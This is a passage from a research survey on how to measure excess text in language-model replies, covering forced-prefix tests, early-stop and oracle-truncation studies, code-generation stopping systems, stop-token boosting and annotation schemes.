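| 1,024 | 282.9 | 83.9% | 585.8 | 40.4% |
| 2,048 | 297.3 | 82.7% | 706.5 | 40.0% |

On the school problems, the length levelled off at a little under 300 tokens once the canvas was large enough, as if the model had a typical amount to write. On the competition problems, the length kept growing, and doubling the canvas from 1,024 to 2,048 positions added about 120 tokens without improving accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that masked diffusion models have a strong internal estimate of the appropriate length, but on the competition problems the length evidently depends on the space available. We can't say how much of the added text was excess, because the experiment didn't measure where a sufficient answer ended.

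The continuation account, in which excess text comes from a failure to stop after the answer, doesn't fit diffusion models that write on a single canvas well. These models fill in the answer and the text around it together, so they never reach the end of the answer and then either stop or go on, as an autoregressive model does.

In DiffusionGemma, text after the answer can also change the answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. At first its leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted, but it changed the answer to 8 as it filled in the reasoning further down the canvas. The later text may therefore be why the final answer is right, whereas text after the answer in an autoregressive reply can't have helped produce it and can be cut without affecting it.

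This contrast holds only within one canvas. For longer replies, DiffusionGemma finishes one canvas, adds it to the prompt and starts another, so it writes the canvases from left to right. Even if one canvas contains a sufficient answer, the model can still fill the next.

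## Forced-prefix tests of whether a model stops after a complete answer

A forced-prefix test examines what an autoregressive model does at the exact point where an answer is complete. The experimenter writes a sufficient answer, puts it at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Everything the model adds comes after the sufficiency boundary. Because the experimenter wrote the answer, the model can't have put too much into it.

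### The procedure

Suppose the question is "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" The test then runs as follows:

1. Write a sufficient answer, such as "The largest planet is Jupiter."
2. Format the question as the user's message, open the model's turn and place the answer there, without the end token that would normally close the turn.
3. Run the model for one step and read the stop probability. If the model has two end tokens, add their probabilities.
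4. Let the model continue until it produces an end token or reaches a fixed limit. Record whether it stopped immediately and, if not, how much text it added.
5. Repeat this for many questions, and several times per question if the software picks tokens at random.

The stop probability is the most informative of these measurements. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that gives the end token 45% and some other token 50% will continue every time, and so will a model that gives the end token 1%. A count of immediate stops would not distinguish the two, although a slight change in the prompt could make the first one stop. The added length distinguishes a model that adds "Enjoy!" from one that adds three paragraphs.

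The result also depends on whether the supplied answer is sufficient. If it omits a warning the user needs, the model should continue.

### Results on three small models

Han ran this test on the three fine-tuned variants from the main experiment, and again on a larger Qwen model and SmolLM2. The study reports immediate stops and added characters but no stop probabilities. The table gives added length in Chinese characters for Qwen and in English characters for SmolLM2.

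| Measurement | baseline | anti_underanswer | minimal_boundary | Gap, anti minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B: immediate stops out of 100 | 62 | 48 | 63 | −14 |
| Qwen 1.5B: mean characters added | 2.54 | 4.08 | 2.51 | +1.54 (−0.01 to 3.66) |
| Qwen 7B: immediate stops out of 100 | 49 | 3 | 71 | −46 |
| Qwen 7B: mean characters added | 11.40 | 52.90 | 6.89 | +41.50 (36.62 to 46.39) |
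| SmolLM2 1.7B: mean characters added | 72.7 | 131.5 | 97.6 | +58.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the effect is small. If we treat the two sets of 100 continuations as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference in immediate stops is about 0 to 28 points, and the interval for the difference in added text just includes zero. When anti_underanswer continued, it added about 8 Chinese characters on average (a short phrase of about five tokens), compared with about 7 for baseline, so the variants differed mainly in how often they continued.

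The gap also differed between prompts. Under a neutral prompt, anti_underanswer added slightly less than baseline (a gap of −0.14 characters, with an interval from −1.48 to 0.84). Under the scope_minimal_sufficient prompt, which asks the model to cover only the current request, it added 3.22 characters more than baseline (0.56 to 7.28). This is odd, because a model that is generally less likely to stop should add more under both prompts. A few long continuations may explain the second gap, since its interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

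The 7-billion-parameter result is much clearer. The anti_underanswer variant stopped immediately in only 3 of 100 cases and added 52.90 characters on average, or roughly 29 to 35 tokens by Qwen's rule of thumb. However, the two Qwen tests define an immediate stop differently. The 1.5B test counts a stop only if the model added no characters, while the 7B test uses annotators' labels for the continuations, so a reply with a few added characters could still count. We can therefore compare the 7B variants with each other, but not the baseline's 49 stops at 7B with its 62 at 1.5B.

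We also can't attribute the larger gap at 7B to the model's size. The 7B variants started from a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. All three also used the same system prompt, whereas the 1.5B variants in this test had policy-specific prompts. In complete replies, switching to a common system prompt alone made the gap at 1.5B about four times as large. A forced-prefix test on 1.5B variants with a common prompt would help separate these influences.

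SmolLM2 has the same ordering of baseline and anti_underanswer, but all of its variants continued at length. Even baseline added 72.7 English characters, or about 18 to 24 tokens. The minimal_boundary variant added more than baseline, although its training replies were meant to be the shortest. Its figure comes from a summary table that lists 80.3 for baseline and 133.0 for anti_underanswer, so the gap between those two may be closer to 53 characters than 59. The gap shrank to 38.5 characters when the prompt asked SmolLM2 to stay within the request, which is the reverse of what Han found with the small Qwen model.

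### Comparing the gap with complete replies

The forced-prefix gap can be compared with the gap between the same variants' complete replies. For example, if anti_underanswer wrote 20 characters more than baseline in complete replies and 10 more after a supplied answer, continuing past the answer might account for about half of the difference. Han doesn't make this calculation, and the ratios below are rough arithmetic from the published averages.

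| Model and prompt | Gap after a supplied answer | Gap in complete replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, scope prompt | 3.22 | 18.22 | 18% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, scope prompt | 38.5 | 88.0 | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, average over prompts | 41.50 | 48.62 | 85% |

The gaps suggest, though only tentatively because the two in each row come from different test sets, that most of the extra text comes from content selection at 1.5B and from continuation at 7B. At 1.5B, the complete replies answer 50 test items, while the forced-prefix figure comes from a separate set of supplied answers. At 7B, the gap in complete replies is an average over three prompts that restrict the answer, and the forced-prefix gap comes from 100 other cases.

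The ratio at 1.5B is also very imprecise. Combining the opposite ends of the two confidence intervals gives a range of 2% to 91%, compared with 69% to 105% at 7B. These ranges show the extreme cases, so the 7B ratio is high even after allowing for sampling error.

Even a precisely measured ratio can overstate the share of excess text that a stopping problem causes. Suppose a model normally writes "Jupiter, a gas giant with dozens of moons, is the largest planet." If the experimenter supplies "The largest planet is Jupiter," the model may then add that Jupiter is a gas giant with dozens of moons. These details now come after the complete answer instead of before it, which raises the ratio even though the content is the same.

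### The question stays in the input

Because the question is still in the input, the model can use any plan that it formed before it processed the supplied answer.

G. and Lindsey (2026) provide evidence in *From Simulation to Enaction* that such a plan can survive. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct eight open-ended prompts, one of which asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Across 50 replies to each prompt, its topics covered a much narrower range than the base model's. They concluded that the instruct model had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word.

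They began the model's reply with a topic they chose, such as "Haggis is", and asked the model afterwards whether someone had supplied the opening. In the five domains where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored internal values for the user's message with values from a prompt that asked specifically about haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

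The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer, so the stored values for the question still carried information about the model's own choice of topic after a whole reply about something else. We therefore can't assume that a supplied answer erases earlier plans. The experiment concerned the topic of a reply rather than the amount of content, so it doesn't show that a planned list or caveat also survives.

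Han's training data add to this problem because many of anti_underanswer's training replies presumably continued past the bare answer, so the model would have seen few examples of an end token right after one. Its low rate of stopping may therefore reflect what it learned to include rather than a general tendency to continue.

Repeated attempts could help separate these possibilities by showing whether the model keeps adding the same material, but Han reports only the length of the added text.

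### The supplied text isn't the model's own

A model may also behave differently because someone else wrote the start of its reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect text they didn't write. They used harmless preference questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text into its side of the conversation.

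When asked a plain question with no opportunity to reason first, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its usual choice, depending on how the researchers made them. It never labeled its own text as inserted in this test. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

Recognising an insertion doesn't necessarily change what the model writes next. In one version of the test, Wang and colleagues supplied about 25 words of an answer, ending mid-sentence. In 28% of cases, Opus 4.5 followed the position argued in the inserted text but later identified that text as foreign. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, only two of 14 models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ever commented on a replaced message without being asked.

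Forced-prefix tests have a more serious problem, which Wang and colleagues call resistance. The continuation moves away from the inserted position and back towards the model's usual one. In one example, the supplied text praised blockbuster games. Opus 4.5 completed the argument, then added that it personally leaned towards indie games. A forced-prefix test would count that correction as text added after a complete answer, even though the model was disagreeing with the answer rather than failing to stop.

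Inserted text that opposed the model's usual choice raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 6.5 to 32.4 across the eight models tested. Experimenters can therefore reduce resistance by inserting only answers that the model gives without a prefix. This is easy when the answer is the name of a planet, but harder when the question is ambiguous, because the model might have chosen another interpretation.

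Models can also process unfamiliar text differently without reporting it. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 nats when two tokens share it equally. Five chat models processed one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The difference between a model's entropy on its own replies and on the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

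Higher entropy could move the stop probability in either direction. Suppose a model can only stop, with a probability of 90%, or write one particular token, with a probability of 10%. If we flatten these probabilities by taking their square roots and rescaling them to add up to 100%, the stop probability falls to 75%. If it had started at 10%, the same operation would have raised it to 25%. So knowing that supplied text raises entropy doesn't tell us whether a test will overstate or understate continuation.

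This matters most when a study compares models with different habits. A terse supplied answer looks more like baseline's ordinary replies than anti_underanswer's, so it may be less familiar to anti_underanswer. Part of the gap in Han's test could come from that mismatch. The effect is probably weak at 1.5B, since Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was one of the models in which G. and Lindsey found almost no advantage for the model's own text. It could be somewhat stronger at 7B, where Han found the large gap. Neither G. and Lindsey nor Wang and colleagues measured how recognition affects stopping, so the size of this bias is unknown.

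### Punctuation and formatting

Small details of the supplied text can also change the result. After "The largest planet is Jupiter" without a full stop, a model may add the full stop and then end its reply. Han's definition of stopping at 1.5B requires that the model add no characters, so this would count as continuing. When the 1.5B variants continued, they added only 7 or 8 characters, few enough for such details to matter. A supplied answer that ends in a colon or a blank line can prompt the model to continue, because more text usually follows both.

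The answer must also be in the assistant's turn, because fine-tuning teaches a model when to end its own turns. The role can also affect whether a model recognizes its own text. In one version of the open model OLMo 3, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, G. and Lindsey found an entropy advantage for the model's own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn.

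Software can alter this formatting without the experimenter noticing. If it closes the assistant's turn after the supplied answer, the model begins a new reply instead of continuing the old one. Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how its toolkit for building AI agents adds a user message at the end of a conversation when the last message is from the assistant and the model doesn't support continuing it. The request then goes through, but the result doesn't show whether the model would have stopped after the supplied answer.

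Wang and colleagues found another such artefact. Their evaluation software inserted hidden tags into messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded saved conversations. Opus 4.5's replies cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models' replies disowned the text. Forced-prefix studies should therefore check the exact input that reaches the model and repeat the test with different punctuation.

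### Letting the model write its own prefix

One way to get a prefix in the model's own wording and style is to let the model answer freely, cut its reply at the sufficiency boundary (the point where the answer is complete), and run the model again from there.

The sample must include replies that ended at the boundary as well as replies that went past it. If the experimenter keeps only the replies that went past it, every prefix in the test is one from which the model has already continued once. Some of these prefixes will contain features that make continuation likely, such as a stated plan to make several points, so the test will overstate how often the model continues.

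Self-written prefixes also make it harder to compare variants. If anti_underanswer puts more content before the boundary, its prefixes will be longer than baseline's. Any difference in stopping could then come from the prefixes or from the models.

An experimenter could instead ask the model for a very short answer and paste that answer under the original question. This gives a short prefix in the model's own words, but the prefix can still be out of place there. In G. and Lindsey's topic experiment, the model wrote openings in response to specific prompts such as "Describe haggis". When the researchers placed these openings under the open-ended prompts, the instruct model's entropy was higher in all eight domains than when the openings followed their original prompts.

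If the experimenter has to write the answer, imitating the model's style should help. Wang and colleagues found that the target model explicitly detected inserted text less often when the writer had imitated samples of the model's replies. When a different model reworded inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it more often, but the rewording had little consistent effect on their resistance to it. So matching the style may hide the insertion without preventing the model from arguing with it.

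### Letting one model continue another's text

Another control is to exchange prefixes between models. Each of Han's variants could continue short answers written by baseline and by anti_underanswer. If anti_underanswer adds more than baseline in both cases, the difference comes from the model writing the continuation. If both variants add more after answers that anti_underanswer wrote, the cause is something in the text. This design also shows whether each variant continues its own answers differently from the other's.

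In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (October 2026) used cross-model continuation to study a different failure, in which a model never reaches an answer. They trained a 2-billion-parameter student model to solve geometry problems with guidance from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In one method, the student wrote a solution and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. After training on 900 problems this way, the student reached an answer within 1,536 tokens on 63% of test problems, compared with 78% for the teacher.

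The researchers tested whether the teacher could complete the student's unfinished solutions. When the teacher took over after the first 256 tokens, it reached an answer in 34% of cases, compared with 90% for solutions that the student had gone on to finish. When it took over unfinished solutions at the point where they had hit the limit, it reached an answer in only 3% of cases. This suggests that the text already written strongly affects whether even a larger model will finish. However, the finished and unfinished solutions mostly belonged to different problems, so problem difficulty may explain part of the difference.

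Some of the drop from 34% to 3% came from the test's design, which left the teacher fewer tokens after later takeovers. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 512 tokens after every takeover, the difference between early and late takeovers shrank from 30.6 to 12.2 percentage points. In tests of excess text, two models' average added lengths likewise aren't comparable if one has room for 500 more tokens and the other has room for 100.

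They also recorded the teacher's stop probability at every position in the student's solutions. A single pass over a finished text gives the probability of an end token at each point, so the teacher doesn't have to write anything. Where the student had finished and stopped, the teacher's stop probability averaged 0.98. In the unfinished solutions, it never reached 0.001. Those solutions hadn't reached an answer, so a low stop probability was often appropriate, and the result isn't evidence that the teacher continues past a sufficient answer. But the same measurement at the end of each supplied answer would fill the main gap in Han's results.

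In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt and had the teacher continue the untrained student's unfinished solutions. Surprisingly, this lowered the share of continuations that reached an answer from 18% to 7%. More of them went back over earlier steps (37 out of 91, compared with 22), perhaps because the student's working conflicted with the known answer, an explanation the researchers consider plausible but unproven. If so, a conflict between the prompt and the supplied text can lengthen a continuation, much as disagreement with an inserted opinion did in Wang's experiments.

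In all of these exchanges, the model may still have a plan that it formed from the question. For a more direct control based on G. and Lindsey's method, an experimenter could supply the same short answer twice, once after the original question and once after replacing the stored values for that question with values from a narrower one. If the extra text disappeared after the replacement, it probably came from the model's processing of the question. If the model continued anyway, a general tendency not to stop would be a more plausible cause.

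### Which closed models still allow the test

An experimenter with an open model can supply any prefix and read every stop probability. With a closed model, the company that runs it decides whether users can write the start of the model's reply, which is usually called prefilling. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported prefilling through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

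Anthropic dropped support for prefilled replies starting with Claude 4.6, according to Agno. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that both of those models return an error if a request contains one. The models came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The notes also warn that prefilling code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, and they list 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the change.

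The migration guide recommends instructions in the system prompt as a replacement. A researcher could instruct the model to begin with a particular answer, but this would be a different test because the model would have to write the answer itself, could change the wording, and would still have the instruction in its input when it stopped or continued. Outside researchers therefore can't run a true forced-prefix test on Anthropic's newest models, and it is hard to check whether evidence from small open models applies to them.

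## Early-stop tests of what the remaining text was worth

A forced-prefix test starts from an answer that the experimenter wrote. An early-stop test starts from text that a model wrote, ends it sooner than the model did or would have, and checks whether the result is any worse. Three procedures go by this name:

- The experimenter cuts a finished response at a chosen point and discards the rest.
- Software raises the stop probability while the model is writing, so it has to decide when to stop without seeing what would have come next.
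- The experimenter removes the tails of example responses and trains a model on what remains.

Suppose a reply gives 60 words of background, then the answer, then 40 words of advice. If we cut the advice and readers still get what they need, the advice was dispensable by that measure. A different measure could give a different result. For example, if we checked only whether the answer was right, we would miss the loss of a safety warning. Cutting the advice also doesn't explain why the model wrote it, and it leaves in the background, which may also be excess.

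### Cutting correct responses at the first right answer

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, estimated the most that perfect stopping could save on four reasoning benchmarks. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 output tokens. For each correct response, they counted only the tokens up to the earliest point at which their answer-extraction software would have returned the right answer. They counted wrong responses at full length. This is an oracle test, meaning it uses information a real system wouldn't have, here the answer key.

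| Benchmark | Task | Median efficiency gain | Largest gain | Median share of text after the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad | tracking changes to people's clothes, location and so on | 1.298 | 2.694 | 92.2% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 1.004 | 1.618 | 0% |
| ProofWriter | deductive proofs | 1.004 | 1.309 | 0% |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 1.000 | 1.045 | 0% |

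A gain of 1.298 means about 30% more correct answers for the same number of tokens. On the other three benchmarks, stopping early would typically have saved almost nothing, because the right answer first appeared at the very end.

The two medians for CogniLoad seem to conflict. If 92.2% of all the text were unnecessary, cutting it would multiply efficiency by almost 13. Kaiser and colleagues don't explain the difference, but part of it must come from the wrong responses, which the test doesn't shorten. CogniLoad has many of these. Excluding responses that ran out of room, wrong responses average 1.23 times the length of correct ones.

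For example, the open model QwQ-32B got half of the CogniLoad questions right, and those responses contain about 44% of its tokens. Cutting 92.2% of the text in the correct responses would raise its efficiency by a factor of 1.68. A factor of 1.298 would require cutting only about 52%, so wrong responses don't explain the whole difference.

The rest may come from using a median. If six out of ten correct responses had a 92% tail and the other four had none, the median would be 92% but the average only 55%. The appendix doesn't specify whether the median is over responses or over models, so this is a guess.

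### Right answers that appear by chance

Some of those early answers may be right only by luck. A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people, lists between 20 and 250 changes to them, and asks about one person's final state. In an excerpt that Kaiser and colleagues print, the model EXAONE-Deep-32B works out that Anna has been at the port since the second statement, then starts checking again whether a later statement moved her. If she did stay at the port, the software could have extracted the right answer as soon as the model noted her location, before the model had checked whether any of the remaining statements moved her.

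This is less likely in a school mathematics problem, where the final number usually appears only after the last calculation. That may partly explain why CogniLoad looks so different from GSM8K.

Kaiser and colleagues don't check for chance matches. A check could search each response for a plausible wrong answer, such as another location in the puzzle, and see how early it appears. It could also accept an early answer only if the extracted answer stays the same until the end. Until someone runs such checks, the 92.2% figure is best treated as an upper limit on how much of a typical correct response was unnecessary.

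### Reasoning that continues after a correct answer

Other studies have looked for the same kind of tail in reasoning traces, but they mark its start in different ways. *DyCon* (2026) uses a language model to find the first step that contains the correct answer. *APR* (2026) looks for the first answer of any kind. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compares the model's trial answer at each step with its final answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut the reasoning at successive points and make the model answer from what it has written so far.

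| Study | Where the tail starts | Size of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| *DyCon* | first appearance of the correct answer | typically half to two thirds of steps |
| *APR* | first appearance of any answer | 39.8% in correct responses, 42.5% in wrong ones |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | first trial answer that matches the final one | 41% to 52% of tokens |
| Zhai and colleagues | first point at which a forced answer is correct | 61% to 93% of steps |
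| Guan and colleagues | first point at which forced answers are most accurate | 64.3% of tokens |

These figures measure different things. On GSM8K, Kaiser and colleagues found a median tail of zero, while Zhai and colleagues found that between 67.5% and 92.5% of the steps were removable. Kaiser's test requires the answer to be in the text already, whereas Zhai's requires only that the model can produce it when made to stop. In Zhai's study, QwQ-32B averaged 23 steps on GSM8K but needed only the first 1.2 to answer correctly. Most of the removed text can't have come after the answer, because the model had barely started. It could evidently solve these problems with almost no written working.

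The result also depends on which model answers from the shortened reasoning. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same openings to an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, they could cut only 31% to 60% of the steps. The difference was largest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking's reasoning, where they could cut about 91% of the steps when Qwen itself answered, but only 31% to 34% when GPT-4o-mini did.

Experimenters usually force an answer by inserting the token that ends the model's reasoning, but *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) warns that this may not end it. If the model keeps working in the answer section, the shortened reasoning gets credit for work the model did afterwards. Luck can also affect the result, because Zhai and colleagues take the earliest correct answer even if the model would have given a wrong one a step later.

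Guan and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by forcing 16 answers at each point in the reasoning. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and coding questions, and found that accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the reasoning than at the best point. Luck could produce such a gap even if the extra reasoning did no harm, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. If a model's true chance of answering correctly were 50% at each of 33 points, roughly the number an average response in the study would have, the best point would still show about 75% accuracy on average with 16 answers per point.

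This bias is small when nearly every answer is right, which may help explain the differences between benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the tail was 78.8% of the reasoning, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the tail was 61.4% and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

Changes in accuracy from one point to the next are better evidence, because they don't depend on picking the best point. Early in the reasoning, gains were more common than losses. Later, most steps made no measurable difference, and in some stretches losses outnumbered gains.

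### When later text checks the answer

Text after the first correct answer may be there to check it, so it isn't necessarily excess. The model has no answer key to confirm its first answer, so a check can be worthwhile even when it changes nothing. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks the first point at which software can verify a correct answer, but doesn't treat everything after that point as redundant.

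An oracle test, which cuts each response just after its first correct answer, understates the value of checking. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 problems out of 100, and checking corrects 10 of the other 20, for a total of 90. The test would count the checking on the first 80 as waste, but would cut the 10 corrected responses only after the correction. It would therefore show that responses could be much shorter with no loss of accuracy, while a real system that always stopped at the first answer would get only 80 right.

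*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes the choice to stop or continue in terms of two probabilities: that the answer would be right if the model stopped now, and that it will be right if the model continues. Two chains of reasoning might each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer if the model continues. If stopping now would give a right answer 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second, an early stop helps the first and hurts the second. An average over both would show no effect.

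The same paper explains why comparing long responses with short ones can be misleading. Models tend to finish easy problems early, so long responses are mostly attempts at hard ones. Long responses can therefore be less accurate even if the extra reasoning never made an answer worse.

Checking can also prevent the model from giving a right answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) gives two examples from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model repeatedly reached the correct answers, 279 and 237, but kept verifying them until it ran out of tokens and never gave a final answer. Stopping at the first correct answer would have made both responses correct.

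In the figures from *APR*, the text after the first answer was about as long in wrong responses as in correct ones. In the wrong responses, this extra text didn't lead the models to the right answer. But the comparison can't show how often checking worked, because a response that corrected its first answer counts as correct.

To test whether checking is worth the extra text, researchers need a stopping rule that doesn't use the answer key. They can apply it to every response, right or wrong, and compare overall accuracy with and without the rule.

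### Code after a finished function

Code suits this kind of comparison because test cases can show whether a shortened program still works. In *When to Stop?*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave five code models the opening lines of a function, with comments describing what it should do. Three experienced programmers then read 2,000 outputs and cut whatever they could without changing what the code did. Their agreement on where to cut was 0.998, where 1 is complete agreement.

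Between 59% and 100% of the outputs contained excess text, depending on the model and programming language. Some models wrote extra functions, others wrote tests, and some repeated comments without ever writing the requested function. On Python problems, CodeLlama-7B always ran to the 300-token limit, although the needed code averaged 51 tokens.

These were mostly base models, trained on files that often hold several functions along with tests and comments. Guo and colleagues think this is the main reason for the excess. If so, the models had learned to follow one function with another. The exception was Phind-CodeLlama, a version of CodeLlama-34B with further training on programming problems and their solutions. On Python, its outputs averaged 121 tokens and 59% had excess, compared with 270 tokens and 97% for CodeLlama-34B.

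Guo and colleagues then built CodeFast, a system that stops the model as it writes. A small classifier predicts at each token whether the needed code is finished, and a majority vote of these predictions at the end of each line decides whether to stop. Generation became 1.34 to 4.52 times faster, with almost no change in the share of problems solved (from 41.2% to 41.0% for CodeLlama-7B on Python). Because the rule applied to every output and didn't use the test cases, this is stronger evidence that the removed code was dispensable than an oracle cut provides. However, the models date from 2023, the tasks were short functions, and the measure doesn't count the value of a usage example or a test that a programmer might have wanted.

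### Raising the stop probability in ordinary replies

Ordinary replies can rarely be tested for completeness. MinimalLM, the system in *Say Less, Mean Better*, boosts the end token, checks where the reply may end, and instructs the model to answer within about 200 words.

The software here always picks the token to which the model gives the highest score. MinimalLM adds this amount to the score of the end token:

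$$\text{boost} = b \times g \times 1.1 \times \ell \times m$$

The last term, m, is the gap between the highest score of any token and the score of the end token. The length factor, ℓ, rises from 0 to 1 as the reply grows from a lower to an upper threshold. The researchers set these thresholds near the 25th and 50th percentiles of each model's usual reply lengths. The factor g depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The completeness check sets b to 1 where the reply may end and to 0 elsewhere.

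Suppose the thresholds are 253 and 405 tokens, g and b are both 1, and the end token is 4 points behind. Halfway between the thresholds, ℓ is about 0.35, so the boost is about 1.6 points and the model continues. Near the upper threshold, the boost exceeds 4 points and the reply ends. Because the boost grows with the gap, it would also close a 10-point gap at the same length. Without the check, the boost therefore works much like a length limit, and it can end a reply where the probability of stopping was almost zero beforehand.

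The completeness check allows the boost only after a complete sentence or code block, and only if all brackets are closed. If a reply reaches the overall limit of 1,024 tokens, the system trims it to its last complete sentence, which was necessary in only 5 of 990 replies.

The researchers tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 330 questions. The table shows what each part of the system contributed. Another language model judged whether replies were incomplete and scored them out of 10.

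| System | Tokens saved | Score | Judged incomplete | Cut off mid-sentence or mid-structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 8.42 | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| Boost only | 32.6% | 7.51 | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Boost and check, no instruction | 19.8% | 8.22 | 21.7% | 0.3% |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 8.07 | 22.0% | 0.6% |
| Full system | 47.6% | 8.04 | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The boost alone left 59.3% of the replies unfinished, yet it passed the researchers' test of similarity to the original replies because it changes only where a reply stops, and the text before that point is identical to the original. When a user asked for an explanation of the base rate fallacy and five examples of how politicians use it, the boosted reply broke off in the middle of the third example. The full system gave all five examples in 421 tokens, compared with 618 for the unmodified model.

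The row with the boost and check but no instruction is the most useful for judging what the rest of a reply was worth, because those replies are also beginnings of the originals. Cutting about a fifth of the text lowered the average score by 0.2 points. The share judged incomplete rose by 7 percentage points, but the judge was unreliable about missing content. Its labels agreed with a human reading at only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The amount cut also doesn't show how much text was excess, because the system chose where to stop based on length and punctuation, not on whether the user had a sufficient answer.

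The instruction alone saved 45.3% of tokens, and the full system, which added the boost and check, saved only slightly more, at 47.6%. The instruction also changed what the models wrote. The full system's replies kept 37% of the original content, compared with 58% when the researchers cut the originals to the same length, but they scored higher, at 8.04 against 6.46. This fits content selection, although the instruction may also have raised the stop probability directly.

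A fixed target can also lengthen a reply. In a separate comparison, the original answer to the only mathematics question was 183 tokens long, while the full system's answer was 260.

The researchers had first tried a signal for redundant content. It changed only 12 of 24,021 token choices, and stopping when the text became redundant often cut off useful information that came later. A repeated sentence is therefore not a reliable sign that the rest of the reply contains nothing useful.

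### Removing the tail from training data

He and colleagues used the third procedure to test whether text after the conclusion is worth learning from. They started with 4,780 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by a large Qwen model and a large DeepSeek model. The 27-billion-parameter model that marked the sentences after the conclusion could only delete them, not rewrite anything.

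They then fine-tuned two smaller models, once on the original solutions and once on the edited ones. The table gives each model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, followed by its average response length.

| Fine-tuned model and source of solutions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, tail removed | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen solutions | 36.3 | 45.7 | 3,479 → 1,906 |
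| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek solutions | 41.1 | 49.8 | 4,967 → 1,942 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen solutions | 81.4 | 83.5 | 520 → 499 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek solutions | 81.3 | 83.3 | 511 → 443 |

The Llama model improved on all three sets, by about 9 points on average. The evidence from the Qwen model is much weaker. With Qwen solutions, its score on MATH500 fell from 85.8 to 84.4, and nearly all of its average gain came from AMC23, where it rose from 62.5 to 70.0. Each AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so the model solved only three more problems.

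Shorter training examples might have helped regardless of where the cut fell. To test this, He and colleagues removed endings of similar average length at random points in the reasoning, while keeping the final answer. The Llama model then averaged 29.0, compared with 41.1 when trained on the original solutions. It averaged 49.3 when the cuts were made by a small model trained to imitate the editor. So the position of the cut matters, and cutting too early lowers scores. The control doesn't rule out some benefit from shorter examples, because random cuts also removed steps that the solution needed. He and colleagues note that fully separating the effects of length and position would take further experiments that control for length.

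They also used a fixed model to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each sentence of the original solutions. The estimate rose over the part that the editor kept and fell over the removed ending, so by this measure the ending did not help confirm the answer. But all of these solutions were correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often later checking corrects a wrong one.

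The better fine-tuning results don't show why the original models wrote the tails, or whether the part the editor kept was already longer than necessary. They also don't show how much of the new models' improvement comes from choosing different content and how much from stopping sooner, because the edited examples contain less checking and also end sooner after the conclusion.

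## Annotating and rewriting responses to locate excess

Forced-prefix and early-stop tests deal mainly with text after the answer. Researchers have to examine complete replies to find excess on both sides of the sufficiency boundary. An annotator can mark the excess, or a rewriter can shorten the reply to find out how much of it was wording and how much was information. Han used both methods.

### Labelling a reply

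An annotator could apply Han's planning-failure and stopping-failure labels as follows:

1. Write a sufficient answer to the request, allowing for any limit the user has set.
2. Read the reply up to the first point at which it has given that answer, and mark the boundary there.
3. Look at the text before the boundary. If some of it could go and the answer would still be sufficient, mark a planning failure.
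4. Look at the text after the boundary. If there is any, mark a stopping failure.
5. Label the reply "mixed" if it has both failures and "none" if it has neither.

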